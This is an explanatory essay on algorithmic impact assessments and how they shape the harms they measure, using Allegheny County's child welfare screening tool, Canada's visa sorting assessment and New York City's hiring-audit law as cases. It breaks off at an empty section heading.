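# The co-construction of impacts in algorithmic impact assessments

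## The argument that assessments define the impacts they measure

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured account of what an automated system may do to people. A company or public agency produces one so that someone can use it to change the system, limit its use or drop it. Legislators, officials and campaigners took up the idea in the late 2010s, as software came to support decisions about loans, policing and welfare. They borrowed the form from older impact assessments, the best known of which are environmental.

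An environmental impact assessment compares conditions with and without a project. For a proposed gas pipeline, assessors might estimate how much pollutant a nearby river would carry if the pipeline were built and how much it would carry otherwise. The difference is the impact on the river. People mostly care about that number because pollution can make them ill or ruin their crops, but the assessment measures neither harm. Linking the pollutant level to a child's illness takes a chemist who knows how the toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician who knows what it does to the body, and perhaps a psychologist who knows how it affects learning.

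*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that this gap exists in every kind of impact assessment and is likely to be wide for algorithms. The paper distinguishes harms from impacts, two words that most people use interchangeably. A harm is what a person or community suffers, or may suffer, because of a system. An impact is the category or measure an assessment uses to represent that harm. Harms depend on the circumstances of the people who suffer them, but impacts have to be standard enough for an official to compare cases. An impact is therefore a proxy that assessors measure in place of the harm itself.

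"Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability: The Co-construction of Impacts" predicts that assessors will use whatever measures they already have. Computer scientists have developed many ways to check whether a system treats demographic groups differently, mostly for the groups protected by Title VII, the American employment discrimination law. Assessors who start with those tools will find disparities between those groups and may find little else.

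For their account of accountability the authors go to Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who broke it into five elements:

1. an actor, who gives an account of a system and its effects (usually the developer, or the agency that uses the system);
2. a forum, which questions and judges that account and can call for changes;
3. a structured relationship between actor and forum;
4. the content of the account and the criteria for judging it;
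5. the consequences that follow.

Maranke Wieringa adapted this scheme to software. Many actors, at different stages of a system's life, may answer to several forums, inside or outside their own organisation, for part or all of the system. Metcalf and colleagues add the requirement that actor and forum justify to each other how they built their accounts, including why they chose one measure over another.

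That addition matters because of the paper's central claim, that impacts and accountability relationships form together. If a regulator can block the pipeline over water quality, the developer has a reason to hire people to measure it, and the regulator can base its ruling on their measurements. If the forum also includes people who fish the river, other measurements become worth taking. Metcalf and colleagues call this co-construction, a term from science and technology studies, the field that examines how scientific knowledge and social arrangements shape each other. They later strengthened the claim. Their draft abstract of September 2020 described impacts as objects "constructed for evaluative purposes", while the published abstract calls them "co-constructed accountability relationships", which makes the relationship part of what an impact is.

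Impacts are real even though people construct the measures of them. When the paper says that people construct a measure, it means that this is how something real becomes visible to an institution. A poverty line is a fair comparison, though not one the paper makes. The people below the line are poor, even though officials decide where to draw it and other officials could have drawn it elsewhere.

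### The assessor's regress

Suppose an agency carries out an impact assessment to find out whether its software harms people. The agency considers the assessment good enough if it identifies the harms the software could cause. But the agency relies on the same assessment to learn what those harms are, so it has no independent way to check whether the assessment missed any.

Metcalf and colleagues call this circle the assessor's regress, after the experimenter's regress that the sociologist Harry Collins described in studies of scientific controversies. Collins's best-known case was the search for gravitational waves in the 1970s. Physicists needed a working detector to find out whether there were waves to detect, but they could check that a detector worked only by seeing whether it registered the waves. Collins argued that further experiments alone could not break the circle, and that the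 physicists broke it by agreeing on whose results to trust.

The proposed solution has the same structure. The regress ends with a forum that has a legitimate relationship with the actor and the power to order changes. In this forum, people with different kinds of knowledge, including those the system affects, deliberate until they agree that the assessment covers enough of the possible harms and weighs them correctly, though they can never be certain that the list of harms is complete.

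Proponents of this argument hold that no single party can define impacts alone. A regulator that decrees a list of impacts, as Canada's government does with a scored questionnaire, lacks the field research, technical knowledge and contacts in affected communities to know whether the list is adequate. A company has most of the technical knowledge, but its products record only what its engineers built them to record, and no outsider can compel it to change. It also has room to decide what the law means, a problem the legal scholars Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh call legal endogeneity. Legislators leave a duty vague, managers interpret it in ways that suit the business, and in time the managers' interpretation becomes the accepted standard of compliance. The risk is greatest where a company is both the actor being held to account and the forum that judges it, as when Facebook commissioned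 a report on its own role in Myanmar and then chose how to respond.

Outside auditors are independent, but they cannot see design documents or order anyone to act. The paper's evidence suggests they can still achieve a good deal. Joy Buolamwini's Gender Shades audit found that commercial facial analysis systems were least accurate on dark-skinned women, and a follow-up with Inioluwa Deborah Raji found significantly less bias in the systems the audit had covered than in comparable systems it had not covered. Affected communities often know the harms best, but they cannot inspect the code or halt the system.

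The argument contains two claims, one about knowledge and one about authority. The first is more convincing, since it is hard to think of a single body that knows both how a model works and what it does to a family. The second is that no party alone has the authority to demand changes. This seems too strong for regulators, because a legislature can grant an agency that power.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

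Since August 2016, staff who screen child welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a predictive score. For each report, software combines county records into a number from 1 to 20, which the screener and a supervisor consider when deciding whether to send an investigator. State law requires the county to investigate allegations that meet the legal definition of abuse, so the score affects decisions about the remaining reports, many of which concern neglect.

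According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the first version used more than a hundred factors from child welfare, jail, mental health and other records to make two predictions. It predicted how likely the child was to be placed outside the home within two years if the county investigated, and how likely somebody was to report the child again within two years if it did not. Screeners saw the highest score of any child on the report.

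Metcalf and colleagues build their example on criticism of the tool by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. The two outcomes, repeat reports and removals, record what callers, the agency and the courts did, not whether a child was abused. Neither captures a child whom nobody reports. Eubanks also argued that the records come from a system that already watches some families more closely than others, so a model trained on them will predict more of the same scrutiny. In a public letter to the county, Eubanks (2018) added that the data cover families who use public services but not those who pay for help privately, and quoted a county official, Erin Dalton, as saying, "We definitely oversample the poor."

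The Allegheny County Department of Human Services rejected the charge that the tool merely predicts the child welfare system's own behaviour. It considered both outcomes, placements and reports, reasonably independent of the agency, because judges order placements after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, and reports come from the community. But judges rule only on the families the agency brings to court, and even an outcome that is independent of the agency can be a poor guide to what happens to children.

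The county came to largely agree with its critics about repeat reports. It stopped predicting them in November 2018, explaining that the scores tracked serious abuse and neglect less well and that reporting is the most racially disproportionate step in the process. In a later review of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) wrote that the repeat-report model had "lacked face validity". Metcalf and colleagues still described a tool with both predictions more than two years after the change.

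The county's better evidence comes from its analysts' comparison of scores with medical records, which found that 0.65 percent of children with the highest placement score had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, against 0.03 percent of those with the lowest. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services also cites an analysis by Rittenhouse and colleagues, who estimated that, among the highest-risk reports, the tool cut the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. This is evidence against the fear that the tool would deepen racial disparities, though investigation rates are again a measure of what the agency does.

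The tool remains in use and now predicts only removal by court order, a proxy for harm. But on its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". An older version of the page referred to "future involvement in child welfare", which is closer to what the model predicts.

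The paper acknowledges that the case is a limited illustration of impact assessment, because no law required an assessment of the tool and the county did not make one under that name. The proxy is in the tool itself. The paper warns that an assessor who accepted the tool's categories as neutral would add a second layer of proxies to the first.

### Who judges the forum

If a legitimate forum ends the regress, somebody has to decide that the forum is legitimate. Metcalf and colleagues tie legitimacy to consensus among experts and affected people. But to know whether the right people have joined the consensus, one must already know whom the system harms, which the assessment was supposed to find out. Judging the forum's legitimacy is therefore circular too. Metcalf and colleagues come close to conceding this when they quote the accounting scholar Michael Power on the "regress of mistrust",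 in which inspectors are themselves inspected.

They also write that the regress becomes "less visible" when institutions work well. That claim is about when people stop asking, which can be too soon. In one of the paper's own examples, environmental regulators, a forum with a settled method, set permissible levels of lead exposure that later research found had damaged children's cognition and behaviour.

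*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton et al., 2022) reports on discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others. Participants objected to the widening of surveillance and asked that affected families have more say over predictive tools. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which runs one such tool, wrote in its summary of the study that the concerns "did not appear justified", noting that nobody had shown participants the evidence on racial gaps. The county may be right on that point, but it was deciding which objections to its own tool counted. Outside the county, Justice Department lawyers were examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023).

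*Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), by most of the same authors, addresses the difficulty by adding a third party to the actor and the forum. The forum must answer to the public, usually through the courts, so that people can challenge a lax regulator as well as a careless company. This fits the environmental precedent better than the 2021 paper by Metcalf and colleagues, which credited the main American statute, the National Environmental Policy Act, with letting agencies demand changes from developers. The Act in fact requires federal agencies to study the consequences of what they do and approve, but not to choose the cleanest option, and much of its force comes from lawsuits over poor studies. Suing over algorithms is difficult because plaintiffs often lack documents about the system, struggle to show standing to sue, and face disputes over which expert evidence a court will admit.

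A right to sue does not end the regress either, since one can still ask who oversees the judges. But it lets people outside the original consensus reopen the question, which seems more useful in a forum than legitimacy in the abstract.

The regress may also be easier to escape than the comparison with Collins implies. Physicists could not feel a gravitational wave, whereas people who lose a benefit or a child know it without any assessment. Even for physics, the philosopher Allan Franklin objected that experimenters can calibrate a detector by feeding it a known signal. Assessors could similarly check whether their method would have caught the known harms of past systems. The regress is hardest to escape before a system goes into use, when it has not yet harmed anyone, and for harms spread so thinly that no single person notices them.

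### What makes one measure closer to harm than another

The authors want impacts to be as close as possible to harms, which raises the question of what "close" could mean if people construct impacts. The position is consistent as long as people construct the measure but not the harm. The authors mostly write this way, referring to "real-world" harms that proxies can miss. They weaken this position when they add that harms cannot be delimited without an assessment.

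Assessors can compare two proxies without perfect access to the harm by checking both against a third source that neither the agency nor the developer produces. The county did this when it used hospital records to conclude that removal was a better target than repeat reports. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, extended this method to a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of child protection workers could consult the score for some reported families and not for others, and the researchers followed the children through statewide hospital data. Admissions for injury were 21 percent lower where workers had access to the score, while the overall rate of investigation did not change.

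The study is part of a research programme led by two of the Allegheny tool's designers, though the trial was preregistered. Its result is good evidence that a tool that predicts removal can reduce injuries, but it does not show that removal is a good proxy for harm, because the workers did not simply follow the score. They seem to have used it as a prompt to look harder at things the model left out, such as recent changes in the family.

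Hospital records have gaps too. Chronic neglect may never lead to an admission, and the records don't show what an unwarranted investigation does to a family. A paediatrician and a parent under investigation could agree on every number and still disagree about which measure comes closer to harm, because they have different harms in mind. The paper's case for bringing affected people into the forum is strongest here, because no data set can settle that disagreement.

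### How firms absorb the duty to assess

Andrew Selbst, a law professor, raises a related worry in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), which examines how companies would change an assessment law in carrying it out. Any such law depends on the firm's cooperation and leaves it discretion, because the firm holds the information and the expertise. Lawyers inside the firm will try to limit liability, managers will protect revenue, and both will shape what the firm writes down. This is close to legal endogeneity, but Selbst is more hopeful, because the paper separates two purposes of assessment. The first is to make firms think about harm early and reduce it, and Selbst expects the firms' habits to get in the way of this, at least in the short term. The second is to leave a record of what firms tested and decided, which regulators can later use to write better rules,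 and even grudging compliance produces some of that record.

Metcalf and colleagues would agree that self-study is better than no study. The disagreement is over what weak assessments lead to. A decade of them will make later reform harder if firms' early definitions of an impact become the legal standard. But if the definitions stay open to change and the assessments reach people who can use them, those years will be practice for doing better ones. The outcome depends a good deal on whether anyone outside the firm can read the assessments.

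*Assembling Accountability*, a longer study by the same authors that Data & Society published later in 2021, turns the argument into a scheme for comparing real regimes. The scheme has ten components: sources of legitimacy, actors and forum, catalysing event, time frame, public access, public consultation, method, assessors, impacts, and harms and redress. The catalysing event is whatever triggers the assessment, such as a purchase or a scandal, and redress is what people who are harmed can obtain. A regime can be strong on one component and lack another. It might, for example, have a careful method but no public access.

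For the cases of Canada, New York, Colorado, Myanmar and the European Union, four questions cover most of this ground:

- Who gives the account of the system?
- Who judges it?
- What counts as an impact, and which harms does that leave out?
- What follows from the judgement?

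## Canada's assessment of its visa sorting system

Canada's federal government has turned its list of impacts into a scored questionnaire. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete the questionnaire and publish the result before using software to make or support decisions about people. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee in charge of government spending and administration, and its secretariat maintains the questionnaire.

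Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers software that only sorts applications by complexity, even if an officer makes the final decision. It also protects applicants who are neither Canadian nor in Canada.

### From answers to a level

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the form has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Risk questions about data are worth up to 55 points, and those about effects on people and the environment up to 52. The other risk questions cover the project (up to 22 points), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Officials revise the form from time to time, and an earlier version had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation.

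The risk score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Mitigation lowers the risk score by 15 percent, but only if the department earns at least 80 percent of the points available for steps such as consulting outsiders, checking data for bias and keeping an audit trail.

Each level brings its own duties. The table gives some of them as they stood in the directive's April 2023 text.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Outside experts to consult | Special approval | Can software decide alone? |
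|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | None | Yes |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | None | Yes |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | Head of the department | No |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | Treasury Board | No |

A system with a risk score of 90 out of 169, or 53.3 percent, is at level III. If the department has earned 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5 percent, the risk score falls by 15 percent to 76.5, which is 45.3 percent of the maximum, and the system drops to level II. With 61 mitigation points, or 79.2 percent, it stays at level III, where the head of the department has to approve the system and a human has to make the final decision. Level II has neither requirement.

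The form covers far more than New York City's hiring law, which prescribes a single measure, but it adds everything into one total. A system with the maximum score for its type of decision and for every effect in the impact section, and zero elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36 percent, which counts as "moderate". No real system is likely to score this way, partly because some questions about vulnerable groups fall under the project heading. But the example shows that the level is only loosely tied to harm to people, since nearly a third of the points depend on the data a system uses.

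The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs staff who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it is lenient for risk questions, where a department that never looked into a possible effect gets the same score as one that looked and found nothing, which is an example of the assessor's regress.

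### The visitor visa system

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, has used software since 2018 to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated the models for both countries and added a third for all other countries, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister to use in Parliament. The applications are sorted into tiers of low, medium and high complexity, according to a brief the Bellissimo Law Group submitted to Parliament. Rules written by experienced officers are used to pick out complex cases before the models sort the rest.

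For routine applications, the software also approves the applicant's eligibility, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. Eligibility means that the person meets the requirements for a visit. An officer then checks admissibility, such as criminal records and security, and makes the final decision. If the software does not approve eligibility, an officer assesses that too.

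The department published its assessment of the system in January 2022. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *Is This Not Enough?* that only nine of the document's 65 risk questions invite a long answer. The department's answers put the system at level II (moderate), though the department chose "little to no impact" on the question about rights and freedoms. Both ratings can be correct under the rules because the level depends on the total points from every part of the form.

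The department justifies the low rating mainly by noting that the software can approve an applicant's eligibility but cannot refuse an application. Officers make every refusal, and IRCC (2022) stated that the system never recommends one. According to the assessment, officers do not see the sorting rules or the system's analysis of an application, and they can reopen an eligibility approval if they find a problem. The department also trains them not to treat the absence of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

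This separation is a good answer to the fear that a machine will wrongly turn someone away, and it is stronger than in Allegheny County, where call screeners see the score. But the grounds do not cover what happens to people whose applications the software leaves for an officer. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) presents shorter processing times as a benefit of the system, so longer waits for some applicants should count as a possible harm. The department concedes in its 2026 briefing that complexity will "always be a key factor" in how long an application takes. It would reply that automatic approvals free officers to work on harder cases, so everyone may wait less. That is plausible, but showing it would require waiting times for each tier before and after the change.

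The Bellissimo Law Group warned that the models learn from the past decisions of an immigration system with a record of racism and bias. If officers were once too quick to refuse a certain group, a model trained on their decisions could, without refusing anyone, approve fewer people from that group automatically and send the rest to the slower route.

The safeguard is also somewhat circular. The promise that officers make every refusal helps to justify a low rating, but the directive requires a human to make the final decision only at level III and above. At level II, the department keeps officers in charge by choice. If it changed how the system worked, it would have to update the assessment, but it would be revising answers it had written itself.

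The expert review gives limited reassurance. The National Research Council, a federal research body, wrote it in 2018, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) notes that the review predates the directive and does not cover everything in it. The review also predates the third model, and therefore the system's extension to most of the world. The reviewers concentrated on the modelling. They praised the use of a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests that a person can follow, and suggested trying more complex methods as well. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. That was a sensible choice, but a model that its builders can easily explain may still be unclear to visa applicants.

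### What applicants notice

Das and colleagues compared the assessment and the expert review with what applicants wrote online. They first coded the two official documents for disclosures about administrative procedure, officers' discretion and the algorithm. Then, in September 2025, they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit communities about immigration to Canada, the earliest from June 2021. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics. Only three topics were specifically about visitor visas, and these contained roughly 160 posts, about 5 percent of the total. The researchers read those posts closely and identified three gaps between the official account and the applicants' accounts.

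One gap is in what applicants know. The official documents describe the model as easy to interpret, while applicants try to work out from each other's cases how much money in the bank is enough. One poster said an officer had refused a friend a visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada because of insufficient finances, although the friend had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop.

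The documents describe one procedure that applies consistently, but posters suspected that their passport, their travel history or the office handling their file would affect the result. The assessment refers to bias testing for gender but has little on nationality or wealth. The posters' suspicion does not prove unequal treatment, but the system's design does vary by country, with separate models for China and India.

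The third gap concerns time, and it is the study's best example of a harm not captured on the form. Posters compared their waits with the official estimates, which one of them said had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Some were planning around a wedding or a job offer. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November. Officers had already refused them once, and she worried that another refusal would hurt their chances later. A refusal looks reversible on the form because the applicant can try again, but a visa in December would have come too late for this family.

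A department could mention delay under the form's questions about well-being or economic interests. The form also covers how long a decision's effects last. But the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat does not list waiting time among the subjects of the impact section, and a department has little reason to volunteer it.

The study cannot show that the sorting system caused any of this. Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, as Das and colleagues acknowledge, and deleted posts are missing. More importantly, the posters rarely mention an algorithm. They describe refusals by officers under visa rules that would exist without any software, and waits that may come from staff shortages or a surge in applications. The researchers conclude that sorting benefits people with routine applications most, which follows from the system's design, but they did not measure it. The posts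 are better evidence of which harms an assessor should investigate than of how much harm the software does.

Experiments could test whether a different form would have led the department to notice waiting, and there is a little early evidence. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) describes an 80-minute exercise with 38 university students who had some training in machine learning. In teams of three or four, they played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of users. Each team filled in one of three forms, from the Canadian Treasury Board, Microsoft or the United States Chief Information Officers Council, for an imaginary video chatbot. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose version and half a version that interviewed job applicants.

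The students listed their main concerns before and after using the forms. Five students added stereotyping, and all five had used Microsoft's form, which had a question about it. Several who used the American form, the only one with a question about people under 18, began to worry about children. Some who used the Canadian form came away wanting audit trails, which that form covers. Half of all the students changed their minds about which broad value was most urgent.

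Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and describe their numbers as suggestive. Every team used a form, so some of the change may come from spending an hour discussing risks with classmates. Discussion is less likely to explain the differences between forms, because all the teams discussed risks. The results fit the claim by Metcalf and colleagues that the instrument shapes the impacts people find, though the students were assessing an imaginary product and didn't face the budget and political pressures that officials do.

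### Who can force a change

In Canada the actor and the forum are both parts of the federal government. The department that runs the system gives the account, and a senior official there is responsible for it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat oversees compliance and can ask for evidence behind the answers. The department selects its own expert reviewers, according to the secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. To get an exception from the rules, the department applies to another government board.

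The department also helps decide which systems need an assessment. IRCC lists the software that sorts study permit applications as not requiring one because, it says, such tools neither make nor recommend a decision about a client. But the software uses rules developed by officers, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises that even simple systems may fall within the directive if they rely on rules that people developed using their judgement. The department may be right, for example if the tool is older than the directive, but legal endogeneity begins with organizations interpreting the rules that govern them, as IRCC does here.

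Only effects that earn points on the form count as impacts, and the form leaves out waiting and gives little attention to differences between nationalities. The resulting level determines the department's duties, which are real and include bias testing and publication. If a department ignores them, the Treasury Board decides on the penalty. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), which reproduces a reply to a member of Parliament, listed seven published assessments, all at level II. They included a tool that looks for patterns of fraud and another that could approve some Ukrainians' travel applications without an officer. Nobody had found the department in breach of the directive, and it had a perfect score for compliance in the government's latest management review.

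People outside government can read the published assessment and criticise it, as Das and colleagues did. The department also consulted academics and immigration lawyers. None of these people can order the department to revise an answer or stop using the software, and the directive gives nobody a right to sue over a poor assessment.

Applicants can contest their own refusals by asking the department to reconsider or by going to court. Canada's association of immigration lawyers, CILA (2025), asked the department for a clearer way to request reconsideration, with space to list evidence that an officer had overlooked and confirmation that the request had arrived. A successful challenge leads to a new decision on that applicant's visa but does not change the assessment of the system that sorted the application.

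## New York's hiring audits and Colorado's repealed AI law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using software to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law took effect in January 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it that July.

The auditor has to consider only how often the software favours applicants of each sex and race, whereas Canadian officials must consider a wide range of effects. The law is a useful test of Metcalf and colleagues' claim that a regulator cannot define impacts by decree, because New York defined a single impact with a formula.

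### The impact ratio

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law places these duties on the employer rather than the software vendor, mainly because vendors are often outside the city's jurisdiction. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, put the fines at $500 to $1,500 a day. They also point out that the law gives candidates no general right to have a person assess them instead, which is commonly misunderstood. If another law entitles someone to an alternative, for example because of a disability, the notice must explain how to ask for it.

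The required measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. If the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. But employers set their own cut-offs. A tool could place equal shares of men and women above the median but a larger share of men in the top tenth, and the employer may interview only that top tenth.

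Under a US federal guideline known as the four-fifths rule, agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method has an adverse impact on a group. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and an employer with a lower ratio may have a lawful reason for the gap, while one with a higher ratio may still be discriminating.

Local Law 144 does not impose the four-fifths rule or any other threshold. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 satisfies this law by publishing the number, although other discrimination laws still apply. The idea was that applicants could use the published results to avoid employers with bad ones, and employers would then want fairer software.

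### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. The test depends on how each employer runs its hiring, so two employers could use the same product and reach opposite answers about whether they need an audit. Applicants have no formal way to challenge either answer.

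Groves and colleagues traced the narrow definition to industry lobbying. They read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Campaigners asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, as vendors and employers wanted. Few of the comments came from labour organisations, and few described how the details would affect job seekers.

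Between July 2023 and January 2024, the researchers also interviewed 17 people who worked on the audits. Most liked the aim of the law but thought it worked badly. Auditors needed data from vendors, who had no duty to provide any. One client had no records of applicants' gender and assumed an even split because the national population is roughly evenly split. Some auditors guessed race or sex from names, which the rules forbid. Another auditor pointed out that there was so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest firm could easily pick rows of data with excellent results.

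Nine of the interviewees brought up the four-fifths rule, which they considered a flawed target but had to address because their clients cared about it. The city had left the threshold out of its law, but employers still feared federal regulators and lawsuits. This is good evidence for co-construction, because the city set the formula but what a given ratio meant to an employer depended on who else might read it.

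*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for the published audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The search and a follow-up survey of employers found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that posts no audit is violating the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This is an unusually direct form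 of legal endogeneity, since the employers decide what the law covers.

The published audits had suspiciously good results. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors had told the researchers that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Declining can be rational because a discrimination case can cost much more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues calculate at $547,500 a year. One employer had taken down an audit that contained ratios below 0.8, but the researchers could not find out why.

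Metcalf, the lead author of the 2021 paper, co-wrote both studies, so they are not an independent test of its argument. But another team, led by Marissa Gerchick of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, also found few audits. It searched for more than a year and found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

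Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 53 percent of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined.

The earlier study counted individual low ratios, nine in 386, while this one counted reports with at least one, which makes its result look much worse. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If low ratios occurred at random at the earlier rate, about half of all reports that size would contain at least one.

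A larger problem is that 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios and report only how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how far the missing applicants could move each ratio. If *x* applicants are unknown and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate must lie between

selected ÷ (applicants + *x*) and (selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*).

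The lower limit assumes that the software selected none of the unknown applicants, and the upper limit that it selected all of them. Suppose that 20 people of unknown sex had also applied for the job in the earlier example. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate could be between 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33, and 60 ÷ 120, or 0.5. With the men's rate still at 0.5, the women's impact ratio could be between 0.67 and 1.

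The researchers also tried the milder assumption that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. In the example, 10 of the 20 would then be women. The last column of the table gives the results for the real audits.

| Assumption about unknown applicants | Women among the 20 | Possible impact ratio for women | Share of ratios in real audits that could be below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
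| All belong to the group in question | 20 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 70% |
| Same mix as the known applicants | 10 | 0.73 to 0.91 | 28% |

Both percentages assume that the software selected none of the applicants whose race or sex is unknown, so neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that these applicants all belong to one group or that they resemble the applicants whose race and sex are known. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how often the software selected applicants of unknown race or sex, but the law does not require this.

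Some published ratios contain no information about real applicants. An employer without enough records may use test data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

### What pooling hides

The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a vendor's software recommends 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for another. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5. In the combined data, the software recommends 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1.

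Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a less extreme version of this in real records. They obtained data from pymetrics, a company whose software assesses applicants by how they play online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and no racial group had a ratio below 0.8.

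The researchers then examined each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.62 percent had an adverse impact on them, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a gap too large to attribute to chance. Those positions received about a quarter of applications from Black applicants. The company had tried to remove bias from each of its models.

The study shows that a pooled audit can miss the problem, but it cannot show how common the problem is in New York because the applicants came from many countries, the data predate enforcement of Local Law 144, and about 60 percent of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's example of a vendor's audit appears to merge data from different jobs and employers.

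The same study describes how one vendor's software can reject a person for every job they apply for through it. Impact ratios could not capture this harm even with perfect data, because they compare groups, and the people rejected could come equally from every race and sex. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none, more than chance would predict. Some may have been poor candidates, since the researchers could not measure applicants' quality. But when they ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52. The people rejected for all ten positions might have done better by applying elsewhere, but they had no way of knowing that one vendor's software was behind all their rejections.

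### Enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can penalise an employer for a missing audit or notice, but not for a bad impact ratio. Discrimination cases go to other bodies, such as the city's Commission on Human Rights. The department's job is therefore mostly to check that employers publish what the law requires, which it did poorly for the first two years.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the December 2025 findings, reports that the department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's helpline,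 and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Enforcement that relies on complaints cannot work if the complaints do not arrive, and applicants who do not know that software screened them have little reason to complain.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, it promised to direct complaints properly, train its staff and write down its procedures. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. This last change could matter most, because an investigator who watches a recruiter use a score can judge whether the employer was right to claim an exemption.

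By late 2026 the department had more money and staff, a new research division and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. This suggests that employers' lawyers now take the risk seriously, though it is weaker evidence than a fine would be. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

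### A fixed measure and a loose definition

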